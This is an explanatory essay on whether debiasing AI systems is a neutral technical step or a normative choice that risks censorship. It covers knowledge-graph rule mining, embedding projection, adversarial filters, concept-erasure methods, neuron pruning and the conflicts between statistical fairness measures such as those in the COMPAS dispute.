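# Is Debiasing AI a Neutral Technical Step or a Normative Choice That Risks Becoming Censorship?

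## What debiasing is and where the censorship worry comes from

Debiasing means changing an AI system, its data or its output so that a social attribute such as gender or nationality no longer affects the output in an unwanted way. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model, a program trained to predict text, that tended to link "young woman" with "nurse" rather than "doctor". After debiasing, its predictions for the two occupations were more balanced. Gender is the sensitive attribute here, meaning a characteristic that the people responsible for the system want it to ignore.

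Much of the technical literature treats bias as a fault in the data or the program, and debiasing as a repair. Janowicz, Yan and colleagues (2018) questioned this view in *Debiasing knowledge graphs*, asking "whether we want to debias in the first place" and who should have a say in how it is done. In their view, debiasing rests on social norms, or shared expectations about what is proper or fair, and censors might also use its tools.

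### Two senses of "bias"

In statistics, a biased estimate is one that misses in a consistent direction. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) tentatively traces this use to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who measured how far an estimate differs from the true value. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, the average estimate over many samples minus the true value. Bias in this sense need not involve unfairness. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows one kilogram too much has a bias of one kilogram.

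Social bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or depicts social groups, when someone judges that difference unfair. Janowicz and colleagues mention an image search for "CEO" that returns mostly men. They grant that such results may reflect who runs companies today, but they object because a system that learns the pattern might go on to recommend medicine to men and nursing to women. A model can therefore have no statistical bias and still show plenty of social bias, which is the subject of their paper.

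Researchers often switch between the two. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) analysed the abstracts of 6,520 articles with a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share. It placed three of the 18 topics that passed its checks under social and ethical bias. In many of the others, "bias" meant a loss of accuracy, and in a few it meant something useful, such as a preference that engineers deliberately build into a search procedure. The paper also criticises the assumption that neutral AI is achievable. Counting words in abstracts could not show that this assumption is wrong, and for this point the paper relies on older work, including Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 argument that all computer systems embody particular values.

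Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, offer a definition that covers both senses. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. An "error bias" breaks the match between a model and the thing it represents, as the bathroom scale does. An "inequality bias" breaks equal treatment between groups. On this account, anyone who calls a system biased should say which symmetry it ought to respect. Breaking a symmetry can also be an improvement. For example, a financial questionnaire that asks everyone about green cards, which are permanent residence permits for foreigners, would be better if it skipped that question for US citizens.

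### Triples and embeddings

The 2018 paper concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and a second entity or value. *Neural Regression with Embeddings for Numerical Attribute Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the examples (Berlin, CapitalOf, Germany) and (Berlin, hasPopulation, 3,960,000). Large public graphs include Wikidata, which volunteers edit, and DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia. Programs use knowledge graphs to answer questions and supply language models with facts.

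Many of these programs work with embeddings of the graph instead of the triples themselves. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, person or concept inside a model. TransE, a common method, adjusts these lists during training until the first entity's numbers plus the relation's numbers come close to the second entity's numbers, or h + r ≈ t. For example, the numbers for Berlin plus those for "capital of" should be close to those for Germany.

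This arithmetic preserves any regularities in the triples, including those nobody intended to record. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of 18 papers on social bias in knowledge graphs, reports that about 70% of the people in Wikidata are male and 20% female. It also describes a study of a TransE embedding of Wikidata in which the highest-scoring analogy was that woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson. Other high-ranking analogies looked less like stereotypes, and nobody had rated them systematically, so the example shows that such associations can get into an embedding but is only weak evidence of how common they are.

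### Data, schema and inference

Janowicz and colleagues distinguish three places where bias gets into a knowledge graph, and they illustrate each with a small experiment.

To examine bias in the data, they plotted more than one million located entities from the English DBpedia over a map of population density. The entities cluster where people live in Europe, Japan, Australia and the United States, but not across large parts of Asia, Africa and South America. The pattern largely held for DBpedia's other language versions, the place-name database GeoNames, social media posts and even government data, so the use of English alone does not seem to explain it. This is the best supported of their findings, since it compares the graph with something outside it. It also depends on a standard of the kind Waters and Honenberger describe, because coverage counts as skewed only if it is expected to follow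 population. An archivist who expected it to follow the number of surviving documents would identify different places as under-covered.

Bias can enter a knowledge graph through its schema, or ontology, which defines what kinds of things the graph can contain and how they relate. The team that writes the schema builds in its own view of what matters. Vocabularies for points of interest, for example, often have dozens or hundreds of classes for restaurants, bars and music venues but only a handful for rivers and other natural features. In the paper's analysis of the 168 classes that DBpedia used for places in 2015, more than three quarters had almost no weight under PageRank, a measure of importance based on links. That shows the hierarchy is uneven, but not that it is unfair. The paper's comparison of theaters is more telling. GeoNames aims to list every theater that now exists, DBpedia lists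 those of cultural or historical interest, and a Getty thesaurus lists those that matter for works of art. All three use a class called "Theater" and none is wrong, but statistics computed over the members of that class differ between them.

Bias can also arise during inference, when a program derives new statements from old ones. Even a simple query can return different answers from two copies of DBpedia if their servers are set to include different implied facts. "Debiasing Knowledge Graphs: Why Female Presidents Are Not Like Female Popes" takes its main example, and its title, from a program that learns general rules.

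### Popes, generals and presidents

The program was AMIE+, a later version of a system that Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013), in *AMIE*, built to find rules in large knowledge graphs. A typical rule runs: if m is the mother of c, and m is married to f, then f is the father of c. Such rules have exceptions, so the program gives each one a confidence score. In the standard version, the score is the share of the rule's predictions that the graph already contains. For the rule "if X is a pope, X is male" that comes to:

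confidence = (popes recorded as male) ÷ (all popes in the graph)

Knowledge graphs of this kind contain only positive statements, so a missing fact must be treated as unknown rather than false. AMIE works around this by simulating counterexamples from the recorded facts, but it can't produce a counterexample to the rule that popes are male when every pope on record is male.

Janowicz and colleagues extracted all popes, US five-star generals and US presidents from DBpedia and ran the rule-mining program AMIE+ on them. Among the many rules it produced, three had very high confidence: if X is a pope, X is male, and likewise for US five-star generals and US presidents. They note in a footnote that DBpedia had no triple for gender here, so they added one themselves, having chosen three groups they knew to be all male. The result therefore shows what rule mining does with such data, but not how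 often such rules turn up in a graph as its editors left it. The rules also depended on the schema, because without a relation for gender the program could not have formed any of them.

All three are correct, and the authors' point is that they are correct for different reasons.

The rule that popes are men is true by definition. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* states that "only a baptized man" can validly receive ordination, and the pope, as a bishop, must be ordained. A program that applies the rule to the next pope will be right as long as the Church keeps this requirement.

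The rule about generals is true because the list is closed, as the United States no longer uses the rank. Nothing about the rank itself excludes women. But the rule covers every past case and will never produce a new triple, so it is harmless but useless.

The rule about presidents also fits every case on record, but no definition requires it, and there will be more presidents. Janowicz and colleagues call it the most controversial of the three because it "does not align with social consensus", and they do not want a question-answering system to suggest to users that only men can become president. The system's answer about a future president might mislead users about who is eligible, while its answers about a future pope or a sixth star would not.

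The paper treats two different objections to the presidents rule as one, and Kraft and Usbeck's discussion of the same example helps to distinguish them. A list of male presidents is an accurate record, but the inference that people of other genders cannot hold the office is false under US law. Rejecting that inference requires only a correct reading of the law, not a social norm. A program might instead draw the weaker conclusion that the next president will probably be a man, which the law does not contradict. Whether a system should act on that forecast, for instance by ranking men higher when a user asks about likely candidates, depends on what the system is for and what people ought to expect from it. A graph can only describe the world as it is. Kraft and Usbeck openly want inference to start from the world as it should be, though other people will have different views of what that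 is.

The rule about popes also depends on a norm, because one institution sets the definition that makes it true, and many people, including some Catholics, dispute that definition. The paper treats the Church as an authority on the word "pope" but does not treat two centuries of election results as an authority on the word "president". That seems right, but it is a judgment about whose norms count. AMIE+ could not have made that judgment, because it counts triples, and the two rules look the same by that measure.

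### The warning

The authors discuss censorship in three sentences of the conclusion. They write that the topic "walks the fine line between social responsibility and censorship". They say the risk arises mainly because "debiasing itself is not a neutral task" and rests on social norms "that may differ by countries". They then ask, "Will we develop methods that can be used for censorship and manipulation?"

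The paper does not answer this question. It is a five-page vision paper, meant to open a subject, and it appeared in a part of the conference that included a track for "blue sky" ideas. It does not define censorship, give a case of a government or company using a debiasing method to suppress anything, or argue that differing norms lead to censorship. It proposes workshops and panels.

As worded, the question is about misuse. A procedure that strips gender from an embedding might also strip religion or political party membership, and whoever runs it chooses what to remove. This worry would remain even if every honest use of debiasing were acceptable. A different worry is that debiasing done in good faith may itself amount to censorship when it keeps true statements from people who would want them. The "fine line" suggests this second worry, as does the presidents rule, where the proposed remedy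 is to stop a system from drawing a conclusion that fits all its data. For skewed data and narrow schemas, the paper recommends adding a wider range of contributors and using many ontologies side by side. Adding entries on African towns silences nobody, so the censorship question is most serious where debiasing removes something.

Five years later, the paper's first author returned to the subject in *Philosophical Foundations of GeoAI* (Janowicz, 2023), a chapter on AI that works with geographic data. Janowicz writes that if foundation models, the very large models on which developers build other systems, need debiasing, "debiasing may itself be biased". He asks how transparent the process will be and how it will allow for regional, cultural and political differences. He cites a review of 22 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, of which 18 dealt with privacy and one with cultural differences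 in design. He also raises a problem that the earlier paper left out, that debiasing can hide a prejudice a model picked up from society when researchers could have used the model to study it. Like the 2018 paper, the chapter gives these points only a few lines.

Three claims have grown out of this, and a person can hold one without the others. The broadest is that debiasing always involves choosing a norm. A single debiasing decision that required no such choice would refute it, and correcting the legal error in the presidents example may be one.

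Showing that debiasing is a normative choice is not enough to show that it can become censorship. People make normative choices when they set a speed limit or an exam syllabus, but rarely call them censorship. Whether debiasing can become censorship depends on what censorship is, who makes the choice, what it removes and whether the people affected can tell.

The last claim, that numerical and transparent selection reduces the risk, goes back to *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (2021), in which Keidar, Zhong and colleagues scored relations for bias before anyone decided which to remove. They stated outright what had been an open question in 2018, that debiasing is "at risk of becoming censorship", and wrote that they "aim to minimize" that risk. They did not test whether a ranking does so. A ranking could make the choice of target less arbitrary while leaving the decision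 with the same people.

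## How an attribute is removed from a model

In every method for removing an attribute, a person or team, called the operator, first names the attribute and supplies examples of it, such as pairs of words that differ mainly in gender or a list of people with their genders. An algorithm uses these examples to find where the attribute shows up in the model's numbers, then changes those numbers to produce an altered embedding or model.

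Researchers check the output for leakage and collateral loss. Leakage is how well a newly trained program can still predict the attribute from the output. Collateral loss is the other information removed along with the attribute, which researchers usually measure as a drop in accuracy on a task such as predicting a person's profession.

### Projection

The simplest method is projection. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied it to an embedding that represented each word as 300 numbers and was trained on Google News articles. This embedding produced the analogy in the title.

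They found that much of the gender information lay along a single direction. Subtracting the numbers for "she" from those for "he" gives a rough version of that direction, and combining several such pairs gives a steadier one. Let d be the direction, scaled to length one, and let o be the embedding of an occupation. The dot product o·d, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, measures how far o points along d. Projection subtracts some or all of that part:

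o′ = o − λ(o·d)d

The operator chooses λ, the strength of the removal, between 0 and 1. Suppose o = (0.6, 0.8) and d = (1, 0). Then o·d = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Setting λ = 1 removes all of this 0.6 and gives (0, 0.8), while λ = 0.5 removes half of it and gives (0.3, 0.8). The second number, which here represents everything except gender, does not change.

In 2020 Bourli and Pitoura extended the method to knowledge graphs, applying it to occupations in a TransE embedding. They tried both full removal, or "hard" debiasing, and a "soft" version with λ below 1. Kraft and Usbeck report that the correlation between gender and occupation disappeared, at least by the projection measure itself, but that stronger removal made the model less accurate. The formula does not determine how much accuracy to give up.

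Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to break the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female". Their method therefore applies the subtraction only to a list of gender-neutral words, such as "flight attendant" and "shoes". They also needed people to judge which associations were stereotypes, so they paid ten online workers, all in the United States, to rate each analogy the embedding produced. At least half of the raters called the pairing of "nurse" with "surgeon" a stereotype, while the paper lists "convent" and "monastery" as an appropriate pair.

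### What projection leaves behind

Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested in *Lipstick on a Pig* how much gender information survived this treatment. They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly male before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most strongly female, and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender lean for 99.9% of the words before debiasing and 92.5% after. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words could label the gender lean of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy after debiasing, compared with 98.25% before and 50% for guessing.

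Another method pushes gender into a single number during training so that users can drop that number later. In the same tests, the classifier was even more accurate on this method, at 96.53%.

The attribute survives projection because most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were. "Nurse" is now no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that sorts job applications could therefore still learn to prefer words typical of men's CVs.

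These figures come from the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so leakage for ordinary words may be lower. It is also debatable how much of the remaining gender information should be removed. Bolukbasi and colleagues aimed to keep links within stereotyped subjects, such as those among fashion words. A cluster of fashion words also helps a classifier guess gender, so it can count as leftover bias or as meaning worth keeping. When they tried to separate the two, the results varied by word. On a scale from football to softball, they estimated that gender explained 67% of the link between "receptionist" and softball, but almost none of the link between "pitcher" and softball. They concede that such associations usually combine gender with other factors and can be hard to separate.

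### The adversarial filter

Deleting the attribute from the source data does not solve the problem either. Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, removed the gender triples from a graph and found that the embedding still captured gender. A person's embedding also reflects their other triples, which are enough to infer gender from.

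They therefore worked on the embedding itself, using two small neural networks that train against each other. One network, the filter F, takes a person's embedding h and returns an altered version F(h). The other, the discriminator, predicts gender from F(h). Training adjusts the discriminator to make its predictions better and the filter to make them worse. A penalty keeps the altered embedding close to the original, so the filter minimises this sum:

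w × ‖F(h) − h‖² + (the discriminator's success at predicting gender from F(h))

The operator sets the weight w. A large w protects the original information, and a small one favours hiding gender.

The data covered people from the United States in DBpedia. The raw graph was so inconsistent that the team cleaned 11 relations by hand, which left about 200,000 triples and 44 occupations. They tested TransH and TransD, two successors of TransE. A classifier predicted gender with an accuracy of 0.67 or 0.68 before filtering and between 0.44 and 0.54 afterwards, which is roughly the level of guessing.

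The effect of the removal on occupation prediction depended on the embedding. Accuracy stayed at 0.48 or 0.49 with TransH but fell from 0.49 to between 0.41 and 0.44 with TransD. The paper's claim that occupation prediction did not suffer holds only for TransH.

Arduini and colleagues described this as work in progress, and it is now part of the field's history. A filter trained to defeat one discriminator may still leave the attribute detectable by a different program. An adversarial method that Fisher and colleagues published in the same year also left some of the targeted bias in place. Kraft and Usbeck suggest this was probably because related information in the embedding still pointed to it.

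### Concept erasure in 2026

Most current research on this problem is called concept erasure, which means altering embeddings so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from them. The strictest form requires the altered embeddings to be statistically independent of the attribute, so that no program could use them to predict it better than by guessing. *MUtE* (2026) points out that independence is not enough as a goal. A procedure that turned every embedding into the same constant would achieve it but erase all other information too. A usable method also needs a goal for what to preserve.

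LEACE (2023), a widely used method, gives the groups the same average embedding while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Linear classifiers, which only weight the numbers in an embedding and add them up, then can't distinguish the groups. The embeddings may still not be independent of the attribute, so other classifiers can succeed. For example, if one group's values are −1 and 1 and the other's are all 0, both groups average 0, but distance from zero separates them completely.

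*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method, Obliviator, that aims to remove the nonlinear traces of an attribute that earlier methods leave behind. It passes the embeddings through a series of small networks, each of which reduces their dependence on the attribute while preserving other information. The measure of dependence it uses also picks up nonlinear patterns. The tests used Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled by gender and 28 professions, and two sets of Twitter posts with dialect as a proxy for race. On these data, Obliviator reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting the attribute to chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

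Obliviator usually removed less of the other information when the operator also supplied labels for what to keep, such as each person's profession. With those labels and embeddings from a DeepSeek language model, it hid gender with only a mild drop in accuracy on professions. The drop was greater with embeddings from the older model BERT. Akbari and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the loss reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not necessarily a fixed link in the world. Hiding race also lowered accuracy more when they skewed the posts so that 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English.

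*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, July 2026) applies the projection formula repeatedly. It trains a small neural network to predict the attribute, finds the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and subtracts part of the embedding along that direction, as in o − λ(o·d)d. Every eight rounds, it trains a new network to detect what remains of the attribute. It keeps each change small and allows changes only in directions in which similar real embeddings vary, on the theory that changes in other directions would distort unrelated information.

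The text experiments covered 13 language models and three attributes: gender, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and whether an answer is safe. Each method was allowed to lower accuracy on a control task, such as predicting profession, by at most one percentage point. Within that limit, a new classifier predicting the removed attribute scored on average 18.3 points above guessing after LEACE, 4.3 after Obliviator and 1.6 after the strongest version of MANCE. When the limit was three points, MANCE could stay within it in 37 of 39 cases, and in those cases the classifier did no better than guessing on average.

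Attributes were harder to remove cleanly when they were closely tied to the information the researchers wanted to keep. Gender correlates strongly with profession, and MANCE hid gender completely in only 3 of the 13 models with one point of loss allowed, and in 12 with five. The result was similar for photographs of faces, where the researchers erased each of 40 facial attributes in turn while trying to preserve five others. MANCE stayed within the limits for nearly all 40 when those five were only weakly correlated with the target. When they were strongly correlated, as "wearing lipstick" is with "male", it did so for 19 or 34, depending on the loss allowed.

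Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured collateral loss only on the control tasks they chose. Their results would not show damage to information that those tasks did not test.

The newest of these methods dates from October. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that turns each embedding x into an erased version z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from z and the attribute's label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z does not need to carry it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for any dependence between z and the attribute. The operator supplies only the embeddings and the attribute labels, and does not have to specify which task matters.

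The table gives approximate results for Bias in Bios. The first column of figures shows how accurately a classifier could still predict gender, where chance is about 56%. The other two show how accurately a classifier could predict profession when gender was about that predictable.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
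| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The improvement over Obliviator is large, although the Llama result shows noticeably more leakage than the others. The comparison did not include MANCE, so it does not show which of the two newest methods is better. All four language models are small by the standards of late 2026.

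An operator can also give the decoder a different label from the true one and get back an embedding with the attribute changed. Simai and colleagues used this to make a language model's text less toxic. At a strong setting, the average toxicity score of its continuations fell from 0.163 to 0.018, but the text became less fluent and strayed further from the prompt. They warn that the same decoder could steer a model towards undesirable behaviour, and that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee".

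### When the attribute and the wanted information are linked

The mathematical guarantees in that paper assume that the attribute is independent of everything the operator wants to keep. The paper notes that when it isn't, no method can erase the attribute completely without losing some of the information the operator wants. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chest X-rays to work out what happens in that case.

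They imagined a hospital that shares embeddings of X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital does not want others to learn from the embeddings whether a patient had a chest tube, since that is part of the patient's treatment history. Doctors often use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the two are closely linked. In their data, from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

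Suppose a score for collapsed lung averages 1 when the condition is present and 0 when it is absent, whether or not there is a tube. The average score is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal. It could do so by making the score useless for diagnosis. If the score is to remain useful, the simplest way is to lower it by 0.77 for every image with a tube:

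| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Tube | 0.23 | −0.77 |
| No tube | 1 | 0 |

Patients with and without tubes now both average 0.11, but anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can still infer tube status from the score, because a patient with a collapsed lung scores 0.23 with a tube and 1 without. The score also reflects the diagnosis less well. A typical patient with a collapsed lung and a tube now scores only 0.23 more than a healthy patient without a tube, down from 1.

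A better algorithm would not avoid this. He and colleagues prove that if the attribute and the task are correlated, an embedding that is fully independent of the attribute but still useful for the task must reveal something about the attribute among people with the same task label. Their proof covers two-valued attributes and tasks. After LEACE was applied in the X-ray experiment, tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A standard check that ignored the diagnosis did not detect this, because it recovered tube status less well than a guess from the diagnosis alone would have.

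Their solution was a modified version of LEACE that removes only what the embedding reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis already suggests. This recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost, but it meant accepting that people could still infer a tube from a collapsed lung. An operator removing gender from biographies must likewise decide whether a system may infer that a nurse is probably a woman.

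### Switching off neurons

Some researchers alter the language model itself instead of its embeddings. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for individual neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, that respond to social attributes. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a single attribute, such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and the same sentence with "Muslim". The English set had 70 pairs covering age, gender, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, and religion. For each neuron, they measured how much its average activity changed between the two prompts:

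bias score = average over all pairs of |activity for prompt 1 − activity for prompt 2|

They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, between 1 and 40 at a time. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, that was at most 0.031% of the neurons in the layers they studied. The model kept on average 99.49% of its performance on five tests of language, knowledge and reasoning.

Switching off neurons had an inconsistent effect on bias. Bias was scored on multiple-choice questions, and a positive score means that the model leaned towards stereotypes. Switching off the five neurons that responded most to religion lowered the religion score from 5.33% to 3.67% on questions that do not contain enough information to settle the answer, but raised it from 3.74% to 4.63% on questions that do. Switching off 40 neurons made both scores worse than in the original model. In a larger model, switching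 off 20 neurons moved the score on questions with enough information from 3.84% to −1.67%, which means that the model leaned against stereotypes.

Results varied just as much between single examples. After the researchers switched off five neurons that responded to race, the model no longer included a threat to shoot when it completed a story about a Black man and a police officer. But the same change introduced hostility into a story about a Latino family moving house, where there had been none.

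Martra and colleagues attribute this to the formula's absolute value, which discards the sign of the difference, so a neuron that strengthens a stereotype can receive the same score as one that weakens it. To tell them apart, they propose new prompt pairs in which the prompt that leads to the biased response is known in advance. Somebody would have to decide which prompt that is before running the algorithm.

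Even if the score had a sign, it would measure how the model reacts to an attribute, and that reaction is not always prejudice. One pair describes a patient, heavy in one version and light in the other, who comes in for a checkup, and ends with what the doctor believed. A model might respond differently to the two versions because of a stereotype about weight or because weight is relevant to health.

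### The attribute is an input

In all of these methods, the operator specifies the attribute by supplying data. Projection needs word pairs, which determine a direction d. The filter and the newer erasure methods need a label for each example, and neuron pruning needs pairs of prompts. If the operator replaces "she" and "he" with the names of two religions or two political parties, the formula o − λ(o·d)d stays the same. How well the removal would work depends on how clearly the embedding represents the attribute.

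The formula does not distinguish a prejudice from a fact or an opinion. Suppose "pope" and "president" both had the embedding (0.6, 0.8), with the first number representing maleness. Full projection would turn both into (0, 0.8). For "pope", this would delete part of the Catholic Church's definition of the office; for "president", it would delete a pattern in who has held the job so far. An operator who wanted to treat the two words differently would have to leave "pope" off the list of words to change, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with "queen".

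The strength of a correlation does not determine whether it should be removed. Chest tubes are correlated with collapsed lungs because doctors use them to treat the condition, while the association of nurses with women reflects who does the job and how people write about it. An algorithm receives both as correlations, and a stronger one shows only that removing it is likely to reduce the model's performance more.

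Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple boundary in their embedding separates gender-neutral words from words with a gender in their definition, so a classifier could extend a short list of examples to the whole vocabulary. But the classifier would extend a judgment already contained in those examples, and an operator who began with a different list could get a different boundary.

The attributes that Avitan and colleagues erased show how general these tools are. Many developers would be glad to remove sycophancy from a model, but few would want to remove the information about whether an answer is safe, which a model could use to avoid giving dangerous answers. The researchers erased that information as a test case, using the same steps and settings as for gender.

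The choice of attribute doesn't have to be arbitrary, but even an operator who only wants to correct a legal error, as in the presidents example, has to know the law before choosing what to remove.

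## Choosing the measure and the target

After choosing an attribute, an operator must decide how to measure bias and what result to aim for. The measure is a number that describes how differently a system treats two groups, and the target is the value it should have. There are many measures to choose from. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) mentions a 2018 survey in which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan listed 21 technical definitions of fairness, without trying to be complete. Some of these definitions conflict, and nothing in a dataset determines which one to use.

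### Demographic parity and predictive parity

Suppose a program predicts people's professions from a knowledge graph. Demographic parity means that it predicts "scientist" at the same rate in every group. The demographic parity distance is the gap between the rates in two groups, A and B:

demographic parity distance = |P(ŷ = scientist | A) − P(ŷ = scientist | B)|

Here ŷ is the program's prediction, so P(ŷ = scientist | A) is the share of group A that the program labels as scientists.

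Predictive parity means that the program's predictions are equally reliable in every group. It compares precision, the share of "scientist" predictions that are right. If y is a person's true profession, then:

predictive parity distance = |P(y = scientist | ŷ = scientist, A) − P(y = scientist | ŷ = scientist, B)|

Keidar and colleagues use both distances to rank relations. They consider demographic parity useful when the recorded facts are biased. A program that perfectly matches a biased record also reproduces its bias.

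A classifier can be fair by one of the two measures and unfair by the other. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, with 50 scientists in A and 20 in B. A perfect classifier labels exactly those people as scientists. Its precision is 1 in both groups, but its demographic parity distance is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

An operator who wants demographic parity could make the program predict "scientist" 35 times in each group. At best, all 35 predictions are right in group A, but only 20 are right in group B, which has only 20 scientists. Precision is then 1 in group A and 20/35, or about 0.57, in group B. The demographic parity distance is zero, but the predictive parity distance is about 0.43.

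The operator could even bring both distances to zero by making the program worse for group A, so that only 20 of its 35 predictions there are right:

| | Precision in A | Precision in B | Demographic parity distance | Predictive parity distance | People with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 predictions in each group, as accurate as possible | 1 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.43 | 30 |
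| 35 predictions in each group, 20 of them right | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The classifier in the last row satisfies both kinds of parity but mislabels 60 of the 200 people. It misses 30 of the 50 scientists in group A and none of the 20 in group B, which many people would call unfair to group A.

Which classifier is unbiased depends on its purpose and on why the groups differ. It is hard to object to using the perfect classifier to fill in missing professions in an encyclopedia. But if a foundation used predictions from the same data to decide whom to invite to a science programme, and group B had few scientists because universities used to exclude its members, someone could reasonably want equal numbers from each group. Fazelpour and Lipton argue more generally in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that justice has "no natural formulation within a purely predictive framework".

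The operator also has to choose which groups to compare. A program with no gap between men and women may have a large one between young and old people, or between rural and urban women. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* treats which groups to compare, and why differences between them matter, as normative questions that the statistical criteria do not settle.

### Measures that cannot all be satisfied

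A dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, made the conflict between measures widely known. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the program satisfied predictive parity, because black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate.

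Both statements about the numbers were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how they can be. The paper used records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended, according to the records. This share is the group's base rate, p. Let PPV be precision, FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates high risk, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk. It follows from these definitions that:

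FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in both groups precision is 0.6 and the program misses 40% of reoffenders. The formula then gives a false positive rate of about 42% for a group with a base rate of 51% and about 26% for a group with a base rate of 39%. So if base rates differ and some high-risk ratings are wrong, a program with the same precision in both groups can't also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both.

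An operator can choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova calculates that equalising the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean missing around 70% of the black defendants who reoffend. Letting precision differ somewhat would allow much more balanced error rates, and Chouldechova suggests this may be better in some cases. The paper does not derive that preference from the formula, and it describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

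The base rates are open to question because, as Chouldechova points out, the records cover only reoffenders whom the authorities identified. According to FBI figures, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and the error affects every measure that uses these records.

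Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. They considered three conditions, which in the scientist example would be:

- Calibration: in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are scientists, and likewise for every other score.
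- Balance for the positive class: scientists in both groups have the same average score.
- Balance for the negative class: non-scientists in both groups have the same average score.

They proved that a program can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The example shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of scientists, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Let x be the average score of non-scientists and y the average score of scientists. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so:

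0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every scientist scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the groups had the same share of scientists, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. One is to give everybody the same score, which meets all three fairness conditions but doesn't distinguish scientists from everyone else.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the program with a human judge would not avoid the conflict. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so the averages can't be the same when the base rates differ.

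These theorems don't determine which condition to drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly avoid recommending one. The theorems also don't show that every condition is worth having.

### Whether the measures are requirements of fairness

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that most statistical criteria of fairness are not requirements for fairness. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A program uses only the label to predict how each coin will land. The program seems perfectly fair, because nobody could make better predictions and it ignores which room a person is in, but it can still violate nearly all the usual criteria.

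For example, suppose half the coins in room A have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, while in room B the chances are 60% and 40%. The program predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. Its "heads" predictions are right 90% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, so it fails predictive parity. Among coins that land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 10% in room A and 40% in room B, so the error rates differ too. Hedden concludes that a fair program need not satisfy these criteria, except calibration, which the coin program meets.

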